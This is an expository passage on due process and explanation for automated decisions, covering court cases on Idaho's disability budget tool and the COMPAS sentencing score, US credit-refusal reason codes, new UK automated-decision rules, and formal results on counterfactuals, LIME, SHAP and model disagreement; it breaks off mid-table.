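Idaho sets a yearly budget for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. An assessor rated each person's needs, such as help with eating or using the toilet. Software then started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each rating. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments. The state had derived the amounts statistically from past records, so the software used a learned model, but one simple enough for anybody to read and check with a calculator.

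The people whose budgets fell sued the state. The US District Court for the District of Idaho, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), found serious faults in how officials had built and maintained the tool. The officials began with 3,512 records but could use only 733, because so many contained errors or gaps. One record listed a person's budget as $24 million. Officials knew they should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. They also had not checked how many people received too little, although their own estimates ran as high as 15%, which would be 540 of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme.

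The state had once let staff reconsider the software's figure, but it had abolished these reviews. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, which suggests that the reviews corrected many mistakes. That percentage does not show that 62% of all budgets were too low, because people who sought a review presumably had better grounds than most.

The judge held that the tool's unreliability violated due process and ordered the state to plan how to improve the tool and test it regularly. The judge also applied the *Mathews* factors to a scoring booklet that the state had kept out of appeal hearings because the publisher feared copying. Assessors transferred points by hand from many pages to several worksheets, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The judge found that this risk outweighed the publisher's possible loss, which a court order limiting use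 of the booklet could reduce.

A federal appeals court had also ruled in 2015 that an Idaho notice was inadequate because it did not say why the person's budget had fallen, even though the state attached the assessment and the budget calculation. If an assessor decides that someone now needs less help with dressing, the calculation shows how much this reduces the budget but gives no evidence that the person has improved. The 2016 judge rejected a later version because an assessor could tick a box saying that she had "verified" a change without explaining how.

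The main obstacle here was poor validation, which the secrecy of the booklet made worse. The plaintiffs' win did not quickly fix either problem. In 2023 another federal judge ruled that withholding the manual for a possible replacement tool was "antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), the civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs. The group's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, says the state has yet to introduce a fair system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

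### A secret risk score in sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a person's record and interview answers with data on other offenders. It rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation, and Loomis appealed because the company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the answers.

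The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld Loomis's sentence. He had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his past, such as how often police had arrested him. The justices thought this gave him enough opportunity to challenge the result. They also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The sentencing judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

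Reports containing COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings that the tool's weights are secret, that no validation study has been done for Wisconsin, and that research suggests the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The warnings include no guidance on how far to discount a particular score, so a judge who reads that the tool may be less accurate in Wisconsin still has to guess whether Loomis's score is too high, too low or about right.

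It is also hard to verify that a score was not decisive. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. The judge may have been right, since the sentence had other grounds, but people are often poor at judging what influenced them.

The obstacles in this case were secrecy and the lack of local validation. Nobody showed that COMPAS was too complex to explain. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers, and that the majority had still refused to accept a brief from its maker.

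### Whether testing a model can replace explaining its decisions

None of these three cases involved a model that experts could not follow even with full access. American courts have therefore given little direct guidance on models like the lender's 400 decision trees, and legal scholars disagree about what due process would require for them.

Coglianese argues in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, drawing partly on work with David Lehr, that an agency can satisfy its duty to give reasons by describing what the model is for, how it works in general and what data it processes, and by showing that it performs as intended. Similarly, an inspector can fine a company for storing food at the wrong temperature without knowing exactly how a thermometer works. Courts already defer to agencies that rely on complex machinery and mathematics. The public could comment on the main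 design choices before the agency starts using the model, as it does on new regulations.

Coglianese expects models that reduce errors and costs to pass the *Mathews* test "quite easily". Human officials get tired, hold biases and sometimes invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, so even an opaque model may be an improvement. An agency that kept a less accurate human process only because people could explain it would harm claimants by making more mistakes.

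*K.W.* is consistent with this position, because Idaho had no adequate validation to offer. Houston is harder to reconcile with it. The district had given teachers a general description of the method, and the judge accepted that using the scores was rational, but teachers still could not check whether their own scores were correct. Evidence that a model works well on average cannot replace a check on an individual result. The thermometer comparison has the same weakness, because a food company that disputes a reading can use a second thermometer, while the Houston teachers had no second way to obtain their scores. Coglianese and Lehr partly concede this. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, quotes them as saying that probably the only meaningful way to identify errors would be a proceeding that fully explores the algorithm and its data.

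Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, argues that governments should use models that show which factors they used and how much weight each received. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he says a black-box system "offers no notice", because the person affected cannot learn what counted against them. He gives the example of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after facial recognition software matched him to surveillance footage. Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while seeking information about the software.

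Rane (2025), in *Position*, makes a related argument to machine-learning researchers. Rane argues that disclosure could solve the problem for older scoring tools, but that no transparency rule can make a model compatible with due process if even its creators cannot say why it produced a result. Rane suggests that an agency might limit the depth of decision trees or publish a plain-language account of a simple statistical model, but should not let a large language model end someone's disability benefits.

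The cases support only part of this. Rane uses *K.W.* as a case study, but Idaho's tool was simple arithmetic, so the case cannot show that opaque models are incompatible with due process. It does show that a readable model is not enough, since people could follow the whole calculation and still not know why an assessor had changed a rating. An opaque model could pass the Houston judge's narrow test of accuracy, since a person with access to the 400 trees could rerun them and confirm her score, but she still would not know the reason for it. The standard for dismissing teachers requires the employer to give the cause in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. A court would probably side with Garrett if it applied this requirement strictly, and with Coglianese if it focused on overall error rates.

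Pasquale's objection would remain even if models were accurate and readable. Pasquale thinks that, in all but trivial or routine cases, people should be able to state their case, have a human decide it, receive an explanation and appeal, partly because whoever judges should be able to imagine being judged in the same way. Courts applying *Mathews* have often left this kind of dignity out of the calculation. Pasquale acknowledges finding no final court ruling on whether due process requires a human to give the notice and hear the case, and none of the three cases settles the question.

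### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually used, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

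The commentary allows several ways of deriving reasons from a score. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 16 | 20 |
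| Age of newest account | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| Time at address | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 51 | 61 | 66 |

The applicant loses the most points on her newest account (8) when compared with people who just passed, but on her debts (7) when compared with all applicants. The lender could truthfully put either reason first, even though the model is completely readable.

The 400 trees do not assign separate points to each input. A lender can instead use feature attribution, for example by starting with a typical applicant's data, substituting the real applicant's inputs one at a time in many different orders, and averaging how much each one moves the score. It then translates the inputs that lowered the score most into standard phrases, often called reason codes. The lender has to make further choices, including who counts as typical, but the applicant sees only the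 phrases. The commentary does not require the lender to say how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders that use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from its sample form if it did not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so either circular may no longer be in force. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it remains when guidance is withdrawn, but the withdrawal can leave lenders less sure how the bureau will enforce it.

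Neither the Act nor Regulation B gives a rejected applicant the right to a human review. She has a better remedy if the problem is a mistake in her credit file. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. The applicant with the namesake could find the store card that way, even if the lender did not mention it in its reasons.

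### Britain's new rules on automated decisions

Four new articles replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that involve no meaningful human involvement. An organisation judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.
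- Article 22C requires safeguards. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) lists them as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the outcome.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and about the safeguards.

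Britain now lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards, which is much the same change that EDRi opposed in the EU.

Article 22C does not specify how detailed the information must be. Under Article 15 of the UK GDPR, people can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take account of the CJEU's 2025 judgment on explanations, but it does not bind them. Like the EU provisions, the UK articles also do not specify how much a reviewer must do.

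Many decisions will fall outside these articles because an official takes part. In their summary of *Hurfurt v ICO, DWP*, a 2026 tribunal case involving the Department for Work and Pensions, Cornerstone Barristers note a strong public interest in disclosure and an inadequate privacy notice, but also that the decision was not fully automated. In similar cases, the main protection against an official who trusts a model too much has to come from outside these articles, including from the general law on how public bodies make decisions.

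### The duty to inquire before acting on a model's advice

In Britain, an official must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This rule comes from a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over school reorganisation. Courts usually let officials decide how much to investigate and intervene only if that choice was irrational. The duty can be heavier when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the home secretary must make fuller inquiries before some decisions to detain migrants.

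The duty applies whether or not software was involved, so it covers decisions that Article 22C does not. It could matter for the Home Office's asylum tools, one of which summarises interviews while another searches policy documents. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. It also warned that inaccurate information could become part of the decision, without adequate safeguards to prevent this.

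If a summary leaves out an asylum seeker's account of a second arrest, a court might well decide that relying on the summary alone was not a reasonable inquiry, because the official could have found the account in the interview transcript. A risk score is harder to check because no document contains the reasons behind it. The official can still ask how often the tool is wrong, whether anyone has tested it on similar people and what information it leaves out. An official who asks none of these questions and always follows the score is open to challenge under *Tameside*, and separately for giving up the discretion Parliament gave her. But the person affected may not know that a score existed, and English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, so these failures may never reach a court.

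## What an explanation can prove about a decision: formal results

According to the CJEU, explanations should help people contest automated decisions. Whether an explanation can do this is partly a mathematical question, because every method for explaining an opaque model calculates a particular quantity. Researchers have proved several results about what a decision subject can infer from that quantity.

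### Recourse and contestation

As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, recourse starts from the view that an applicant was rightly refused a loan because she would not have repaid it. She has to change her circumstances so that she becomes able to repay and the decision changes too. Contestation starts from the view that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change.

Telling her that she would have been approved with another 300 euros of monthly income usually helps only with recourse, and even then it may mislead her. If she gets the extra income by changing jobs, her time with her employer drops to zero, which may lower her score. Huang and Grote note that counterfactual explanations often ignore such links between inputs.

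The lender gains if a refused applicant becomes a better risk and comes back, so it has more reason to support recourse than contestation.

### Four methods of explaining one decision

Counterfactual explanations, LIME, Shapley values and Anchors can all work by running the model on altered inputs and recording the results, so they don't need access to its internal workings. In the formulas below, x stands for the applicant's recorded inputs, p̂(x) for her score, and d̂(x) for the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal).

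A counterfactual explanation reports the closest inputs that would have led to a different decision:

x_c = the x′ that minimises ‖x′ − x‖, subject to d̂(x′) ≠ d̂(x)

Someone has to define how close a counterfactual is to the actual case. The model does not determine whether 100 euros of income is a bigger change than six months of account history, and different scales produce different counterfactuals.

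Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model near one person with a short weighted sum. It works in four steps:

1. Create many altered versions, z, of the person's data.
2. Run the model on each version to get its score, f(z).
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the person: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
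4. Find the weighted sum, g, that uses only a few inputs and makes the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

A positive coefficient in g suggests that raising the input raises the score for people like her. The method takes little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered versions. They also warned that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the person, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. Whoever runs LIME can estimate and report how badly g fits, and also has to choose σ, which sets how far "near" extends.

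Shapley values are a form of feature attribution that comes from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to learned models under the name SHAP. The attribution for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and S runs over every group of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a comparison group. The program reveals the applicant's inputs in every possible order and averages how far input i moves the score. A lender's reason codes can be based on this average. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison group's average. With 80 inputs there are about 10²⁴ possible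 groups, so programs usually estimate the attributions from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions for additive attributions of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only once somebody has fixed v, and that the choice of v affects the result. The proof therefore doesn't show that every model has one correct attribution for each person, though people sometimes take it to.

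An anchor, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years after LIME, is a short rule that nearly always settles the decision for similar people. Its precision is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule, B, that receive the same decision as the applicant:

prec(B) = P( d̂(z) = d̂(x) | z satisfies B ) = 1 − δ

Freiesleben and colleagues describe a small model of German loan data. The model refused all 83 applicants in its training data who wanted a loan for longer than 31 months and whose current accounts fell into certain categories.

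### How the comparison group changes an attribution

Suppose a model approves people only if they have a permanent job (A) and a clean credit record (B). An applicant has a clean record but no permanent job, so the model outputs 0. In the comparison group, half the people have a clean record, a fraction *a* have a permanent job, and the two are independent.

With neither of her inputs revealed, the average output is 0.5a. Once the program reveals that she has no permanent job, the output must be 0. If it reveals only her clean record, the average is a. So revealing the job first lowers the output by 0.5a, revealing it second lowers it by a, and the Shapley value for the job is the average of the two:

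φ_A = ½ [ (0 − 0.5a) + (0 − a) ] = −0.75a

| Share of the group with a permanent job | Group's average output | Attribution for her lack of a job | Attribution for her clean record | Her output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | −0.675 | +0.225 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 | −0.075 | +0.025 | 0 |

Both rows have the same model, applicant and refusal, and the same counterfactual explanation, that a permanent job would have got her approved. The attribution is nine times larger in the first row only because more people in the comparison group have permanent jobs. If nobody in the group had one, the attribution would be 0, even though a permanent job is the one thing she lacks. A lender could get this result by comparing her only with other casual workers.

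Each of these figures correctly measures how her lack of a job separates her from a particular group of people. But she cannot interpret a figure without knowing who is in the group, and a reason code such as "employment status" does not specify the group.

When inputs are correlated, the credit each one receives also depends on how the unrevealed inputs are filled in. Suppose a model uses only income, but postcode follows income perfectly. Lundberg and Lee's definition fills in the unrevealed inputs from people who share the values already revealed, so postcode receives half the credit for the prediction because income can be inferred from it. Their usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent, and postcode then receives none. An applicant who suspects that the lender marked her down for her neighbourhood could get either answer about the same model.

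### Impossibility results for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an applicant who sees a negative attribution for income often cannot infer that a higher income would have helped, though she will probably conclude that it would. Their results cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the comparison group's average. It is linear if it gives each input its own separate attribution whenever the model just adds up separate effects.

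This example shows the problem. The applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, half the comparison group earn 1,000, and the other half earn 5,000. Two models use income and nothing else:

| Monthly income | Score from one model | Score from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3,000 (the applicant) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3,200 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the models have only one input, a complete method must attribute to it the whole difference between her score and the group's average, which is 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04 for both models. Yet a raise of 200 euros would get her approved by one model and lower her score with the other. The attribution depends on how the models treat people whose incomes are far from hers, but her question is about what a small change in her own income would do.

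Bilodeau and colleagues showed that someone can always construct such a pair if the models are flexible enough. Consider any procedure that looks at an attribution and guesses whether the score rises or falls as the input increases. Specificity is its worst-case chance of being right about models whose score rises, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance for models whose score falls. The theorem states that

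specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always guessing "rises" achieves 1 + 0. So no procedure that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the input varies continuously, that some of the comparison group lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and that the type of model can combine almost any behaviour near her with almost any behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks can do this, but a model that only adds weighted inputs cannot, and attributions describe such a model correctly. The lender's 400 trees fall slightly outside the theorem because their output changes in steps, but the income example works just as well with steps, so using trees does not avoid the problem.

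A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether attributions work for ordinary models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple measures of slope did better on some of the tabular datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones. The networks were small and each test covered only 20 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often lenders' reason codes get the direction of an input's effect wrong.

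The remedy they propose is to run the model. In the income example, scores at 3,000 and 3,200 euros settle the matter. Questions about a whole range of changes take more runs. If each randomly chosen change has a chance q of revealing that an input matters, the chance of finding out within n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1, 44 runs give a 99% chance. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate q from a limit on how fast the output can change. Decision trees have no such limit because their scores can jump, but the scores change only at the cut-off values in the trees' questions, so the lender can test one input completely by trying a value between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs.

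### Correct decisions and four levels of error

Running the model can show exactly what it does, but a contested decision also raises the question of whether the model was right. Freiesleben and colleagues define this by naming their three versions of a lending decision, which rest on the real outcome, y, on the true probability of repayment given accurate inputs, p(x), and on the model's estimate from the recorded inputs, x̃:

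- normatively correct decision: d* = y
- epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0
- actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

They then separate four levels of error, from the strongest ground for changing a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the person's real outcome | Overruling evidence that the model ignored |
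| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not follow from the person's true probability | Wrong inputs; disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for someone with similar inputs | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model estimates a wrong probability for someone with similar inputs | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

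If the recorded inputs are accurate, epistemic contestability implies both levels below it. A wrong decision about the applicant is also a wrong decision in her neighbourhood, and the model can only decide wrongly about her by misjudging a probability. The reverse does not hold, because a model can be right about her but wrong about her neighbours.

Normative error is separate from this chain, because a lender can be epistemically correct in refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The applicant can rarely prove a normative error outright, since nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

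### What a conflict with common sense proves

Legal scholars have suggested that explanations help people contest decisions by exposing patterns that make no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a pattern in a dataset of 1,000 German loans. Their decision tree refused a person who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive coefficient, which would imply that borrowing more makes a person a safer borrower.

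They searched all the refusals for the closest counterfactual, after letting the tree grow without limit to illustrate a badly fitted model. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example is therefore little evidence of how often such oddities occur, but it is a good test of what they prove.

If the intuition is sound, two applicants who differ only by 38 in the amount requested should get the same decision. The model gives them different decisions, so it must be wrong about exactly one of them. We cannot tell from the explanation which one. The lender may have wrongly refused the applicant who asked for 1,344, or it may be about to wrongly approve one who asks for 1,382.

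A simpler example that Freiesleben and colleagues constructed shows that the refusal can be entirely correct. Each applicant has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender should refuse everyone below it. The learned model is badly wrong:

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

An applicant with x = 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 and is refused. Another with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant rightly objects that such a small difference should not matter. But the true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26, so the lender should refuse both. The mistake she has found is the other applicant's approval, and her own refusal stands.

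LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose an applicant knows that a higher income should never reduce anyone's chance of repaying, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient, w. If the altered versions of her data stay close to the original and vary each input independently, and LIME's average squared error across them is smaller than the variance of w × income, then the model must be estimating some nearby probability wrongly. This is because a curve that never falls can match a falling line no better than a flat line can, and the best flat line has an average squared error equal to that variance. But a wrong probability need not produce a wrong decision. In the constructed example, the model's score at x = 0.6 falls as x rises, when it should increase, yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

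An anchor can conflict with a rule about sufficient reasons, such as that the lender should accept anyone with substantial savings. If the rule is sound and enough nearby cases satisfy both the rule and the anchor, the model must be deciding some of them wrongly. If the rule also covered the refused applicant, it would contradict her refusal directly and she would not need the anchor. The theorem therefore matters only when the rule covers nearby cases but not hers, and then it cannot show that her own refusal was wrong.

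Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are a possible starting point for contesting a decision but a very weak signal, because most models are wrong about somebody. Their conclusion is convincing if the aim is to overturn the decision, but less so under the lower standard that Huang and Grote set for triggering a review. If a model is certainly wrong about either the applicant or someone nearly identical to her, a human reviewer has good reason to look at her file.

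### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three grounds for reversing a decision: predictive multiplicity, wrong inputs and overruling evidence. Predictive multiplicity exists because building a model involves many choices that nobody can fully justify, such as the starting number for random sampling. Other choices would have produced different models that fit the data just as well.

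Suppose the lender's developers build 100 such models, and for one applicant 38 of them approve and 62 refuse. Her true probability and the lender's threshold determine a single epistemically correct decision. If it is refusal, the 38 approving models are wrong. If it is approval, the 62 refusing models are wrong. In either case, at least 38 of the 100 are wrong about her, so the estimated chance that a randomly chosen model errs is

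P(wrong) ≥ min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38

The chance that her refusal was wrong is the chance that approval is the correct decision, because the lender has already chosen its model and that model refused her. Counting the models does not give this chance, so it need not be 38%. Suppose approval is correct for one in five refused applicants with this split. Then 20% of those refusals are wrong, although a randomly chosen model would still err on these applicants at least 38% of the time.

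The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The applicant's recorded inputs are accurate.
- The lender's own model came from the same random process, and the lender has no good reason to prefer it to the others.
- The developers drew the other models at random, without looking at her case. An applicant who kept building models until enough of them approved her would prove nothing.
- One hundred models are enough for a reasonable estimate. Another hundred could easily put the figure at 0.33 or 0.43, and estimates of this kind are slightly too low on average.

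How much weight such a split should get depends on its cause. If all 100 scores lie between 0.48 and 0.52, the models agree on how risky she is, and the threshold happens to fall in the middle. If the scores run from 0.20 to 0.80, the lender does not really know how risky she is, and a closer look at her file is more useful than in the first case.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender with no reason to trust its model over the others cannot defend the refusal. That seems too strong for a split of 38 to 62, since a lender that let all 100 models vote would also refuse the applicant. The split shows that the decision was partly arbitrary. That is a good reason to review it, but not enough to conclude that she should get the loan. How often real models disagree this much has to be measured.

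### Wrong inputs and overruling evidence

Proof that the inputs were wrong can support a reversal more directly. Assume the model gives the epistemically correct decision whenever its inputs are accurate. If the applicant proves that her true inputs are x, not x̃, and the model gives a different decision for x, then the original decision was epistemically wrong. For the woman who was assigned her namesake's arrears, this argument works only if her corrected score clears the threshold, however careless the lender was.

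The lender assumes that the model is correct every time it uses it, so it seems reasonable for an applicant to assume this too, even if she also argues that equally good models disagree about her.

Overruling evidence is information outside the model's inputs that would change the epistemically correct decision, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that using more information cannot increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if a lender makes the best possible predictions. They state the theorem for any threshold, but it holds for a simple count of errors only at a threshold of 0.5.

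New evidence can lead a stricter lender to make more mistakes. Suppose it approves only people whose chance of repaying is above 0.80, and 100 applicants each have a 0.85 chance. It approves them all and makes about 15 mistakes. The lender then learns from new evidence that 50 of them have a 0.95 chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 0.75 chance. It approves the first 50, of whom two or three default, and refuses the other 50, of whom 37 or 38 would have repaid. It now makes about 40 mistakes.

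A threshold of 0.80 implies that a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer. With mistakes weighted this way, the evidence still reduces the lender's expected cost across the 100 applicants from 60 units to 47.5. So the theorem's underlying idea holds if the lender weighs mistakes by their cost, but the applicants as a group may end up with more wrongful refusals.

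Overruling evidence is also harder to use in practice than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that the lender knows the extra fact about everyone and can calculate what it implies. A real lender has no model for calculating what a job contract implies, and it hears about such contracts only from applicants whom they help.

### What a counterfactual can prove

All of these results compare a decision with the lender's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside complaints of discrimination, but Huang and Grote think counterfactual explanations are most useful for these complaints. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that the employer's model would have offered him an interview if he were white and everything else were unchanged. This explanation shows that his race made the difference in his own case, so he does not have to infer that the model is wrong about someone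 similar to him.

A person can contest a decision with a counterfactual that is not the closest one. Huang and Grote imagine a candidate, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. By some measures of distance, the extra year may be the smaller change. They argue that Kenji can still rely on the counterfactual about race, because what matters is whether the employer was allowed to use that characteristic. Programs that search for recourse usually skip race, sex and age because people cannot easily change them, so they leave out the explanations that would be most useful for contesting a decision.

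Ruling out discrimination takes many tests, because changing one characteristic at a time can miss it. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Many models do not take race or disability as an input, and the argument then needs more steps. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled service jobs that required personality tests and was rejected for all of them. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, he still had to show that his illness had lowered the result and did not affect his work. He could support the second point because he had received no complaints about his behaviour in earlier jobs. Another candidate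 might receive the same explanation but have no such record.

Huang and Grote therefore reject the idea that counterfactuals are an easy, complete solution, but they keep a limited role for them. They suggest letting decision subjects choose which changes to test, with advice from a case worker who knows the field. This would stop an employer from picking only harmless explanations. The number of tests would need a limit, since someone with many answers could copy the model or learn private information about other people.

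### What explanations are owed for

Behm's story comes from an earlier argument about why people deserve explanations. The employers gave him no explanation. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised a possible discrimination case and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The right to explanation*, points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with that evidence.

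Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules that govern you, plan your life under them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The right applies to institutions, public or private, that people cannot realistically avoid and that have serious power over their lives.

People need different explanations for different parts of self-advocacy. To influence a rule or challenge its use, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. For example, an employer might explain that it checks credit scores because it takes them as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant can dispute that reason, but might not know what to say if she learned only that her credit score had counted against her. To plan ahead, people need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as what helps borrowers repay.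 A counterfactual about one model does not provide this, because it describes what would change the model's score.

The theorems about LIME and counterfactuals do not affect this kind of explanation, because it does not depend on any method for analysing a single output. But it does require a rule that somebody can state. *The Right to Explanation* gives the example of an Australian program that accused people of welfare fraud after spreading their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners published the method, people with seasonal work could see why it was wrong about them, without an explanation of their own case. But officials had chosen that rule, and they could describe it in one sentence.

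For complex models, Vredenburgh suggests giving people free expert help and describing the model's high-level rules, if necessary by building a simpler model that imitates the original. This helps less with the lender's 400-tree model, because a simple imitation might match it for 95 applicants in 100 and still misdescribe the refusal somebody wants to contest.

Vredenburgh accepts that such rules may be somewhat inaccurate and makes the requirement depend on what is at stake. An institution that makes serious decisions about harms or entitlements should not use a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to meet its rules. A more abstract explanation may be enough when an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, if everyone competes on equal terms. Vredenburgh reads American law as treating credit like an entitlement, because lenders must give reasons for every refusal. On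 that view, a lender that cannot state its model's rules should not use the model to refuse loans.

Others think this asks too much. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Huang and Grote report a related objection, that such a right would hold algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions meet. This is a serious objection to providing a case worker and dozens of tests for every refusal, but a much weaker one to the cheaper step of showing people their recorded inputs and rerunning the model after a correction.

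## Tests of whether explanations describe the model correctly

An applicant can rely on an explanation to contest a loan refusal only if it correctly describes what the model did. She cannot check this from the lender's letter. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who test explanation methods on models they control and can query as often as they like.

### Measuring faithfulness

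The simplest test would compare an explanation with the correct one, but nobody has the correct explanation for a real opaque model. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) therefore built three artificial datasets for which each input's true contribution to each prediction can be calculated, and scored five explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, against those contributions. For real data on incomes and credit-card defaults, where the true contributions are unknown, Katakam removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. The methods' results were close, and none was consistently best.

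Most tests on real models alter a person's inputs and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies. These tests can contradict each other. In this invented example, a model uses an applicant's arrears, low income and large loan to score how strong the case for refusal is, and the test replaces any fact it removes with a typical value.

| Facts that stay as they are | Refusal score |
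|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Arrears only | 0.60 |
| Low income only | 0.30 |
| All except the arrears | 0.85 |
| All except the low income | 0.60 |

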